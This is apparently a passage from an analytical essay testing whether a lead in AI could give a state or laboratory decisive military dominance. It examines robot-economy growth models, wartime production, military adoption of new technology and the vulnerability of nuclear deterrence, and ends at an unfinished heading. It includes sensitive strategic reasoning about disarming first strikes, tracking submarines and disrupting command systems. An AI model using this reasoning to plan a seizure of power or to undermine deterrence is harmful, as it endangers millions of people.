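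*AI 2027* supports its figure by comparing a car factory's weight with its output. Tesla's Shanghai plant weighs an estimated 600,000 tons, based on scaling up the Empire State Building's weight by floor area. The plant makes 750,000 two-ton cars a year, so it produces its own weight in cars in about five months. But it mostly assembles parts and materials that come from elsewhere. A robot economy would also have to copy the steelworks, parts makers and power stations that supply such a plant, which the calculation leaves out.

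Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids this problem by using input-output tables, which record what each American industry buys from every other. He assumes that robots and AI systems replace all the workers, production methods stay as they were in 2017, and the economy reinvests everything it makes. The tables then give a maximum growth rate, g, and a doubling time of:

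doubling time = ln 2 / g

The more technical *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates the growth rate g at 0.56 a year if machines run for as many hours as they do now (a doubling time of about 15 months), and 0.79 if they run almost continuously (about 11 months). These estimates are better evidence than the weight of a car factory because they cover the whole supply chain, but they still assume robots that can do every job in it, which nobody has built.

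### From today's economy to that one

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow at the maximum rate straight away. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* gives a simple model of the transition. Investors put a share s of ordinary output, Y, into an autonomous sector each year, and the sector reinvests everything it produces. Its capital, K, grows by:

dK/dt = gK + sY

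If producing one unit of output a year takes κ units of capital, the autonomous sector matches the old economy, and so doubles total output, after:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s)

T is about five years with 13 per cent of GDP invested and about twelve years with 0.1 per cent. Cutting investment 130-fold makes T only about 2.4 times as long, because s appears inside a logarithm. So a few determined investors could start the process, but even a national effort would take years.

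A more detailed version of the model covers 71 industries. Machinery and metal production double within months, but electricity production grows more slowly because power stations need so much capital. With half-year construction delays and half of output reinvested, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

### What doubling once a year can do

The time needed to multiply output by m is:

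time = doubling time × log₂(m)

A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), or ten years at one doubling a year. If the first two doublings take 4.3 and 2.3 years and the other eight take a year each, the rise takes nearly fifteen years.

If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, ten doublings (about a thousandfold rise) take about four and a half years instead of ten. Forecasters who expect a thousandfold rise within a few years are therefore relying on steady improvements in how the robots are made, as well as on robots copying themselves.

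A short lead gives little advantage at these speeds. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A two-month head start means only about 12 per cent more, since 2^(2/12) is roughly 1.12.

### Where a million robots a month would come from

In *AI 2027*, the zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories worldwide installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, about a twentieth as many.

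Raising robot production from its 2025 level to a million a month takes a 20-fold increase, or 4.3 doublings. If production started 2028 at the 2025 level and doubled once a year, it would reach a million a month in spring 2032. Getting there in one year would require doubling every 2.8 months. Self-replication at the scenario's rate would only double production in that year, so the remaining factor of 10 has to come from converting factories and buying parts from the human economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that trade with the human economy matters most at the start, while there is plenty to "cannibalize".

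The comparison depends on what counts as a robot. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots, the kind that could most easily take over a human worker's job. The scenario's million robots a month include several new kinds, among them vehicles and assembly-line equipment. Manufacturers already make simple drones at that rate, but making a million humanoids a month would require a 750-fold increase in production.

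American plants build roughly a million cars a month, and Denain and Rivière find that building a humanoid robot takes about as much factory floor as building a car. Converting a tenth of those plants would therefore yield around 100,000 humanoids a month, if the parts were available.

Each humanoid robot needs several precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Even if every suitable reducer went into humanoids, current supply would support only about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think a huge surge in demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well.

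*AI 2027* reaches in one year roughly what Denain and Rivière think might take three. Denain and Rivière assume human managers, whereas the scenario has superintelligent ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that such managers could convert factories about five times faster than the United States did in the Second World War, but stress that they are very uncertain.

### What wartime conversion achieved

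American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. Output doubled four times in four years without robots, the same rate the zones would manage on their own. Carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and made engines, tanks and aircraft instead. The economy grew by only about three-quarters over the same four years, so a country can multiply its weapons output without first doubling the rest of its economy.

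Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan shows how long a single factory could take to reach high output. Ford broke ground in spring 1941 and completed its first bombers in autumn 1942, but finished only a few dozen that year. The plant was short of workers and housing, and the Army kept changing the design while Ford was making expensive tools for the old one. By 1944, three years after construction began, the plant was finishing a bomber about every hour.

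At five times that speed, Willow Run would have taken about seven months. Human managers took Tesla's Shanghai factory from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months, though trial production is far below full output. AI managers might have prevented many of Ford's tooling problems, but they would still have had to house the workers.

Denain and Rivière compare how fast production grew before and after several sudden rises in demand. The last column converts their growth rates into doubling times.

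| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| American and European artillery shells, since 2022 | about 1× | 1.7× | 16 months |
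| Small piloted drones worldwide, since 2022 | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |

Even synthetic rubber output, which grew fastest, took about twice as long to double as the 2.8 months the *AI 2027* scenario requires. The American cases also began in good conditions, with many workers unemployed after the Depression and factories idle. But none of these countries had managers who could track every part and every worker at once, so the historical record doesn't rule out a faster conversion.

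### Shells and drones since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments had money and a strong reason to make more artillery shells, but they missed their targets. The European Union promised Ukraine a million shells by March 2024 and delivered about half by then. Before the invasion, the United States made about 14,000 shells a month of the main type, the 155-millimetre. It aimed to make 100,000 a month by late 2025, but was making about 40,000 a month that summer.

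Manufacturers were short of explosives and propellant, and some wouldn't build new production lines until governments guaranteed years of orders. An AI adviser could have pointed out both problems in 2022, but governments would still have had to sign the contracts, and someone would have had to build the chemical plants.

Ukraine's drone makers did much better. They started in small workshops and, according to Ukrainian officials, were producing around two million drones a year by 2024. World production of such drones grew much more slowly, as the table shows, because hobbyists and film crews were already buying them in large numbers. Ukraine could draw on that existing industry, and most of the motors, batteries and electronics came from China.

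A laboratory that wanted weapons quickly would probably do best to copy Ukraine and design them around parts that factories already make in the millions. It might not need many weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones hidden in lorries, and damaged or destroyed some bombers. But the attack took a year and a half to prepare, and Russia kept fighting.

### Which limits would hold

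Machine tools, the machines used to make other machines, would run short early. Binder expects investors to outbid one another for them and for construction workers, which would raise the price of physical goods at first. Permits and grid connections can also delay a Western factory for years, although a government with emergency powers could move chosen projects to the front of the queue.

Minerals seem a less serious constraint over the long run. Binder's calculation in part 1 assumes that extracting copper, nickel and some other metals will take two to three times as much capital as miners turn to poorer ores, which adds only about a week to an 11-month doubling time. Oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar or nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

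Advanced chips are harder to judge. One reader of part 1 argued that chip production might be the bottleneck, because chipmaking is complex and new plants take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but admitted that he hadn't looked into it in detail. Something that makes up a small share of the total can still be hard to expand, as with reducers.

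Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a good reply to the weak-link argument if the expansion takes a decade, but in a crisis lasting months, freed office workers would make poor toolmakers, even with an AI telling them what to do.

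Converting existing industry may help less than *AI 2027* assumes. In part 2 of Binder's series, dismantling existing buildings and equipment for reuse brings forward the first doubling of energy output by a few months at most, because most existing capital is housing or is already used to make things people need. But that model tracks energy and assumes that everyone's consumption stays at its present level. A government at war needs particular weapons and can ration consumption, so the American record of the 1940s is probably a better guide to how much conversion could add to an arsenal.

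### American designs and Chinese factories

If the leading laboratory is American, its country's biggest rival, China, manufactures more. China accounted for nearly 30 per cent of world manufacturing by value added in 2023, and the United States for about 17 per cent. IFR's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) counts 354,000 new industrial robots in China in 2025, of which Chinese companies supplied 55 per cent. The United States installed nearly 38,500, according to InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026), a Greek report on the same figures.

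Suppose the United States and China both come to double their output every year, but the United States starts earlier. To match China's output by the time China starts doubling, the United States needs a head start of log₂(r) years, where r is how many times larger China's base is. For manufacturing as a whole, r is about 1.7 and the head start is nine months. For robot installations, r is 9.2 and the head start is more than three years. Installations show where companies are buying robots, which is only a rough guide to where companies could make them, so the right figure may lie anywhere between the two. OpenBrain's head start of two or three months would be too short even for manufacturing as a whole.

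Allies would narrow the gap. Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States together installed nearly 130,000 robots in 2025. Using that combined figure cuts r to 2.7 and the head start to 17 months. But the designs would be easier to steal if factories in four countries had them.

Better technology might make the gap matter less. If American zones doubled every year and Chinese ones every two years, the United States would overcome a 1.7-fold disadvantage in about a year and a half, even if both started together. Better weapons can also beat more numerous ones, as the coalition showed in the 1991 Gulf War. But China could slow an American build-up in other ways. It refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in robot motors, and it restricted exports of several of them in 2025.

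Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state could reach human-level AI after a rival and still achieve industrial dominance. Such a state might find it easier to clear land, override objections and hold down consumption. Production is therefore a weak route to dominance for an American laboratory unless its lead lasts for years or its weapons are far better.

### Factories are hard to hide

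A rival would probably see a large build-up coming. By Denain and Rivière's estimates, making a million humanoid robots a month would take about two dozen plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and nearly 50,000 construction workers. Satellites can photograph building sites, and suppliers would notice the orders for machine tools and reducers. Converting existing plants would be harder to see from above, but a rival would notice American carmakers making fewer cars.

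Production of small drones is easier to conceal because people can assemble them in scattered workshops, as Ukraine does to protect production from Russian missiles. Rivals could still detect a large build-up from orders for motors and batteries, many of them placed with Chinese companies. If a build-up needed new or converted factories, a rival would probably have at least six months to start its own, bargain, or attack the plants.

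## Whether armed forces can absorb what is invented

After factories deliver new weapons, soldiers have to learn to use them and commanders have to plan around them. Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence for a decisive lead, the 1991 Gulf War, does not cover this stage. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks in a ground war that lasted 100 hours, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Iraq had at least as many troops, tanks and guns, so he attributes the lopsided result to the coalition's lead in military technology.

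But the coalition had owned much of that technology for years. The American M1 tank entered service in 1980 and the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1983, and American aircraft had already dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam. By 1991, crews had practised with their equipment, and mechanics knew how it broke down. The war is therefore evidence of how much a lead in weapons helps once an armed force has mastered them. A laboratory that has just designed something better doesn't have that kind of lead yet.

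### Skill and technology in 1991

Stephen Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argues that technology explains the result of the 1991 Gulf War only in combination with a large difference in skill. By his count, the coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. That is less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, itself a very one-sided victory.

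Technology alone does not seem to explain the coalition's low losses. Two US Marine divisions fought mainly in 1960s-era tanks, which lacked the thermal sights, larger guns and modern armour of the Army's M1A1s. They still lost fewer tanks than the Army did, even though some of the Iraqi armoured divisions they met fought back. In hundreds of practice battles at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s have almost always lost to a resident force that simulates the Soviet-built T-72, the tank of Iraq's best divisions.

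Poor Iraqi skill doesn't fully explain the low losses either, because other badly trained armies have inflicted much heavier ones. Biddle argues that advanced weapons make a defender's mistakes much more damaging, provided the attacker is skilled enough to exploit them.

He tests this on the Battle of 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment destroyed a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard during a sandstorm. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles stood out on the flat desert and barely slowed American shells. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn of the attack, so many crews were probably out of their vehicles when it began. Analysts at the US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, simulated the battle on a computer and then changed the conditions.

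| Change to the real battle | Simulated American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis get a warning | About 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly | 5 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | Almost 50 |
| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans have no thermal sights, and Iraqis get a warning | 39 |
| Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Americans arrive strung out instead of together | More than 25 |

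The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles, so even with all their technology they would have lost more than 70 per cent of their force if the Iraqis had avoided both mistakes. Correcting only one of the mistakes would hardly have helped the Iraqis.

A simulation of one desert battle can't settle the question, but other work on the war also stresses training. *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* (Press, 2001) concludes that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" to defeat Iraq, and points to the superior training and equipment of American and British ground troops.

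Biddle's argument leaves room for a decisive technological lead. Digging in worked in the simulation because thermal sights can't see through earth, and a superintelligence might invent a sensor that can. His account even suggests that a defender's mistakes become more harmful as weapons improve. But the result doesn't depend only on the size of the technological gap. A leader facing a rival with equally good troops would need a larger gap than the coalition had, and troops who already knew how to use the new technology.

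### Money and reorganisation

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains his adoption-capacity theory, which holds that innovations spread slowly among armed forces when adopting them takes a lot of money or organisational change. The money needed depends mainly on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organisational change is greatest when an innovation alters what a force considers its main job, or threatens the status of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

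Aircraft carriers require a lot of both. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it also had the world's best battleships, and its admirals wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and came to use the carrier as a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* notes that all three navies had similar technological opportunities between the wars. Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, 23 years after the British invention.

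Later navies knew what carriers were for but still struggled to use them. A carrier's crew has to launch and recover aircraft from a moving ship while working with the rest of the fleet, which takes years of practice. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. In 2018, Horowitz judged that China, after two decades of work, was only beginning to become competent.

When armed forces are slow to adopt an innovation, the first to master it can gain a long advantage. Horowitz agrees with Ding's theory of economic growth that the first to master an innovation need not be the country that invented it, and he warns that the United States could repeat the Royal Navy's mistake with AI. Horowitz adds in Schneider's interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that China might reach a given level of AI later and still adopt it faster, because old bureaucracies, the budgeting system and relations between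 the president and Congress hold back the American government.

Horowitz's theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. *Book Review*, a student-journal discussion of his book, objects that he defines organisational capacity too vaguely. Analysts could therefore reason in a circle, crediting a navy with the capacity to adopt aircraft carriers because it adopted them.

### Cyber tools, drone swarms and AI command

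The table applies Horowitz's two tests to four uses of AI. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured how much reorganisation each use would take.

| Use of AI | Money | Organisational change | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tools | Low, once someone has trained the model | Low, because hacking units already exist | Fast adoption, by rivals too |
| Drone swarms | Low per drone, high for a large force | High | Wide access, but an advantage for forces that reorganise well |
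| Command systems that advise | Moderate | Low to moderate | Fairly fast adoption |
| Command systems that give orders | Moderate | Very high | Slow adoption unless leaders force it |

Horowitz gives Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to analyse drone video, as an example of easy adoption. It saved analysts' time without threatening any high-status job. A system that coordinates a whole battle is much more disruptive, because the force has to recruit and promote people who understand both combat and algorithms. Senior officers also have to trust the system, which is harder if they can't predict or explain what it does.

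Drone swarms conflict with a military preference for small numbers of expensive, crewed machines. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance for the American military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Swarms also face a technical obstacle, because an enemy can jam or hack the radio signals that drones use to coordinate. Horowitz thinks one person might instead oversee perhaps 50 drones that steer themselves to their targets without communicating with one another.

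Paul Scharre told Rodriguez that he expects cyber operations to adopt AI fastest, but rivals may adopt the same tools just as quickly.

### Why weapons are hard to copy

Slow adoption can also protect a leader, because a rival that steals a design still has to make it work. *Why China has not Caught up yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves a rising power much time or money. Before the First World War, Germany could build battleships comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought* within a few years. China has found it much harder to match American stealth fighters, despite globalisation and cyber espionage.

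Reliability is part of the reason. An F-35 fighter has more than 300,000 parts. If each part had a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given flight, at least one would fail on about 26 per cent of flights. If the chance were one in 100,000, at least one would fail on 95 per cent of flights. Most failures wouldn't bring down the aircraft, but The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine.

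Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such failures is also tacit, meaning that engineers and technicians learn it through practice. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

This favours a leader that already builds complex weapons, not an AI laboratory with no experience of making them. It applies less to small drones built from widely available parts. AI might also weaken the protection. If a model learned enough of the engineers' tacit knowledge to guide a factory, a thief who copied its weights would get much of that knowledge too. The Gillis' evidence is from 2018, and China has since put many more stealth fighters into service, though outsiders can't be sure how well they would fight.

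### What the Pentagon has adopted

The Pentagon is trying to shorten the first part of this process. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that called for an "AI-first" force. He started seven priority projects, including one on swarms and one on AI for battle management, and wanted new commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release.

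If the deadline is met, getting access takes up half of a two-month lead, leaving a month for training. The deadline runs from a model's public release, so it doesn't apply to models that a laboratory keeps in-house. An armed force would need a separate arrangement to use those models, which matter most in Aschenbrenner's argument.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept, an American news outlet, obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had already each agreed to build prototypes under contracts worth up to $200 million. The work covered combat, intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making, and all four agreements provided for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

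According to The Intercept, those prototypes became the basis for tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks, and agreements in 2026 opened those networks to models from several companies. The four original contracts were worth a combined $800 million at most, about a thousandth of one year's American defence budget. Scharre puts all AI spending at roughly 1 per cent of that budget. He calls the contest with China an "adoption competition" because the harder task is changing how the armed forces work.

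The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It then reported that the American command responsible for the Middle East was using Claude during strikes on Iran, including to assess intelligence and identify targets, even as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic over the terms of use.

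These reports are evidence of access and use, but they don't show how much difference the model made. The United States was far stronger than either opponent, and might have achieved the same results with its existing software and staff. To measure the effect, analysts would need to compare how quickly similar units with and without the model found targets, how often they were wrong and what their strikes achieved. Coastal Command's scientists were able to compare attacks on U-boats before and after the change in depth settings. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for a frontier model in combat, so people outside the armed forces don't know the military effect of these systems, and the armed forces may not know it either.

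### Adoption in wartime

Supporters of a fast conversion can answer that armed forces change much faster when they are losing people, so peacetime habits are a poor guide. American carrier aviation matured largely through combat. Ukraine has gone from improvising drones in workshops to making millions of them, and in 2024 it created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems. Its front-line units work directly with manufacturers and can earn points for strikes confirmed on video, which they can exchange for more equipment.

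Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, told Schneider that AI had made small explosive drones more accurate. Ukrainian operators said that pilots in elite units hit their targets up to 70 or 75 per cent of the time, while average pilots did so perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the time, partly because jamming cut the radio link. When AI steered the drone for the last few hundred metres, or in some cases up to two kilometres, the hit rate rose above 80 per cent after about 30 minutes of training.

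If average pilots hit their targets 17.5 per cent of the time, 1,000 drones score 175 hits without AI guidance and 800 with it, more than four times as many. For elite pilots, the gain is only about a tenth. AI guidance therefore reduces the skill a soldier needs, which is an important exception to Stephen Biddle's account, in which technology rewards skill.

Joshi's figures come from conversations with operators and developers, not from a controlled trial, and a hit doesn't always destroy the target. Someone also still has to find the target, supply the unit and get the drone close enough for the guidance to work.

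War speeds up the enemy's adoption too. Russia has copied many Ukrainian methods and introduced its own, including drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so can't be jammed by radio. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says many countries now have at least simple versions of these precision weapons. Years of fast adaptation have made drones central to the war without giving either side a decisive victory.

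A leader whose advantage lasts only months would benefit from wartime adaptation only if its commanders started adapting before the war or learned very quickly once it began. They would have to let junior units buy and modify equipment, accept that some of it will fail, and report results honestly to the designers. The invasion gave Ukrainian commanders a reason to adapt. Generals in peacetime have less reason to replace a familiar weapon with one that a laboratory has just finished.

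### AI as trainer and engineer

AI could also do much of the adoption work. It could tutor each soldier individually, run realistic exercises, rewrite manuals overnight and produce the software that connects a new weapon to old radios and radars. Horowitz developed his theory from cases in which people had to do all of this work.

Suppose an army has 30 brigades, and each must practise with a new weapon at a training ground that can take ten brigades a year. Training them all takes three years. If simulators replace four-fifths of each brigade's time there, it takes about seven months. That is still longer than the leads in *AI 2027*, and it requires commanders to accept that simulators have prepared their troops for combat and to release those troops from other duties.

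Writing the integration software may be easier than getting permission to connect it. An AI system would need access to secret technical data and weapons manufacturers' code, and its software would need to be tested with the real equipment. Mistakes can kill a force's own people. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. A commander would have to judge waiting to be worse than this kind of risk before letting AI-written software control weapons after a week of tests.

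### A new force beside the old one

The most radical answer is to leave the existing organisations as they are and build a new force from autonomous units. It would have no pilots worried about their status and no crews to retrain. Once one drone had learned a tactic, a software update could copy it to all the others. This could avoid much of the organisational change in Horowitz's theory, and his account suggests that younger organisations adapt more easily.

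The Pentagon has tried to get autonomous weapons into service faster than its usual procedures allow. Its Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Better AI might have solved some of the technical problems, but purchasing and production would still have taken time.

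A separate force would also depend on the existing services for a long time, because they control most of the bases, transport, protected communications and intelligence about targets that it would need. In a shared battle, the two forces would have to agree on who may fly where to avoid shooting at each other. Ukraine's drone branch still fights alongside infantry, who hold the ground.

Political leaders could give the new force its own budget and order the services to cooperate. They would also have to decide when its machines may kill without human approval, and who is responsible if they attack the wrong target. A new organisation reduces the number of commanders who have to agree, but the rest would still have to rely in wartime on a force that has never fought.

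## Nuclear deterrence and what rivals can do in time

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991. A state that has them can lose every battle and still destroy its enemy's cities, so even an enemy with far better forces would have a strong reason not to attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that this threat helped prevent total war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Whichever side attacked could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike.

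This arrangement is called mutual assured destruction. Pimpale points out that it depends on several conditions, and that an attacker can defeat it by removing any one of them. Some weapons have to survive the first attack, someone has to be able and willing to order their use, and the damage has to matter to the attacker. Good enough shelters or missile defences would remove the last condition, as would a ruler who didn't care how many of his own people died.

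In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects that a leader in AI could strike first and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. He is counting on sensors that find the quietest submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage weapons and kill commanders, and thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (2025) for *Foreign Affairs*, agree about the stakes. They told Rodriguez that if AI undermined nuclear deterrence, one state could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate others. But they doubt that AI will easily undermine deterrence, because the attacker needs near-perfect success against several kinds of weapon at once, and the defender can take countermeasures against each.

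### Silos

Missiles in underground silos are the easiest to target because silos don't move. In a 2017 article, "The New Era of Counterforce", the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that one American submarine-launched warhead had about an 80 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, up from about 9 per cent in 1985. Two warheads would have a 96 per cent chance of destroying it if their failures were independent (1 − 0.2² = 0.96).

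Greater accuracy also allows smaller explosions, which spread less radioactive fallout. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) draws on Lieber and Press to suggest that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to order one.

The defender's main countermeasure is to launch its own missiles before the attacking warheads arrive. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, but Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. A government with only 10 minutes might fail to launch in time or launch because of a false alarm.

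### Submarines

To destroy a rival's submarines, an attacker has to locate every one on patrol at the same moment. Pimpale describes radar satellites that might detect a moving submarine's wake in some conditions, and laser-equipped satellites that might detect a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather.

A single sighting soon goes out of date. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of 314 square kilometres after one hour, and about 11,300 after six. Pimpale therefore thinks the attacker would also need underwater drones to follow each submarine continuously. If a drone could hear a submarine 10 kilometres away, covering the world's oceans would take more than a million drones. Following each submarine from its port would take far fewer, and AI could help by piloting them.

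The defender can hunt the drones near its own ports, release decoys that sound like submarines, or keep its submarines in defended waters. Sea ice also hides submarines from satellites. AI may recognise a submarine in data that human analysts would dismiss as noise, but only if a sensor has picked up its signal.

### Mobile launchers

China and Russia also carry missiles on large vehicles that can disperse in a crisis. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can move up to 30 kilometres during an incoming missile's 30-minute flight, but only 10 during a 10-minute flight. The attacker needs either a very fast weapon or sensors that can follow the launcher until the weapon hits.

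The coalition that easily defeated Iraq in 1991 flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles and their support sites, but investigators could not later confirm that it had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Lieber and Press argue that sensors have improved enormously since then. Pimpale expects that the radar satellites used to search for submarines will also be used to search for launchers.

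Defenders can hide or protect their launchers with tunnels, camouflage, jamming and dummy vehicles, and AI may help defenders as much as it helps the attacker. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could make deception easier, for example by working out which false signals would best fool an enemy's sensors. If a state with 100 launchers builds 900 convincing dummies, the attacker has to destroy 1,000 targets.

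### Command systems

An attacker might instead leave the weapons alone and prevent anyone from ordering their use. Aschenbrenner suggests that an attacker could do this by killing the commanders. Pimpale thinks hackers probably couldn't disable a warning system outright, but might confuse it, delay it or make officials doubt it.

For this to work, the attack has to block every route by which an order could reach a weapon, and no orders can already be in place. Britain has long prepared for the loss of its government. Each of its missile submarines carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if that happens, and the letter is kept in a safe, where hackers can't alter it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

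A state that feared for its command system could also give more officers the authority to launch. That would make a second strike more certain, but it would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

### Interceptors

An attacker can leave some missiles intact on the ground if it can shoot them down after launch. Pimpale frames this as a question of cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can afford to build more missiles than the attacker can stop. If an interceptor costs $100,000, the attacker can afford to build more interceptors than the defender has missiles.

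Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would lower the price of an interceptor from $10 million to about $1 million, which only matches the price of the missile. Lowering it to $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut.

Even the tenfold cut requires more than cheap research. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 31 to 51 per cent of their money on the direct cost of what they sell and the rest on research and administration. If AI made all the research and administration free, total spending would fall only two- to threefold. But Pimpale argues that much of the direct cost is also for office work. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

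Pimpale has in mind tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit, but an interceptor in low orbit spends most of its time out of range of the launch sites. If one in 500 were in range at a given moment, stopping 100 missiles launched together would take 50,000 interceptors. The country with the missiles could also add decoys to them, attack the interceptors in orbit, or deliver bombs by cruise missile, which flies too low for interceptors of this kind.

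Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles and drones. More than half of these were slow drones. The few missiles that got through did little damage because they carried ordinary explosives.

### Why 99 per cent isn't enough

Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each, either on the ground or in flight. Two layers that each stop 90 per cent would achieve this, since 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 200 is:

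0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or about 13 per cent

On average, two warheads get through. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the attacker could miss no more than about one warhead in 1,900.

In reality the outcomes would depend on one another. Suppose the 200 warheads are on ten submarines, 20 on each, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of sinking each submarine before it fires. The chance of stopping every warhead is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. The average number that get through is still two, but each submarine that survives fires 20.

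In the extreme case, a single flaw has a 1 per cent chance of disabling the attacker's whole defence system. Each warhead still has a 99 per cent chance of being stopped. The chance of stopping all 200 is also 99 per cent, but if the flaw appears, they all get through.

Dependence can also hurt the attacker's odds. If the attacker has interceptors for exactly 198 of 200 warheads and they never miss, it again stops 99 per cent, but two warheads always get through, so its chance of stopping them all is zero. An average interception rate of 99 per cent is therefore consistent with any chance of complete success from zero to 99 per cent.

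Testing wouldn't tell the attacker whether its system was reliable enough. To be 95 per cent confident that the system misses fewer than one warhead in 1,900, the attacker would need about 5,700 independent tests without a failure. Even those would test one interception at a time, and a flaw in the shared software or a new kind of decoy might appear only in a full-scale attack. James Fearon doubts for this reason that AI could make a disarming strike reliable. If the attacker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it has overlooked a problem that would make the strike fail, a calculated 90 per cent chance of success falls to 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9).

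Two warheads could kill hundreds of thousands of people if they hit large cities. Governments seem to take even arsenals much smaller than Russia's seriously. The United States hasn't attacked North Korea, which probably has a few dozen warheads and uncertain means of delivering them to America, though North Korea's artillery within range of Seoul is also a reason for restraint.

However, the defender can't test its forces against the new system either. If its leaders believed that few of their weapons would survive, they might give in to a threat. Pimpale argues that a state able to make such threats credibly would have enormous leverage without firing a weapon.

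### The American atomic monopoly

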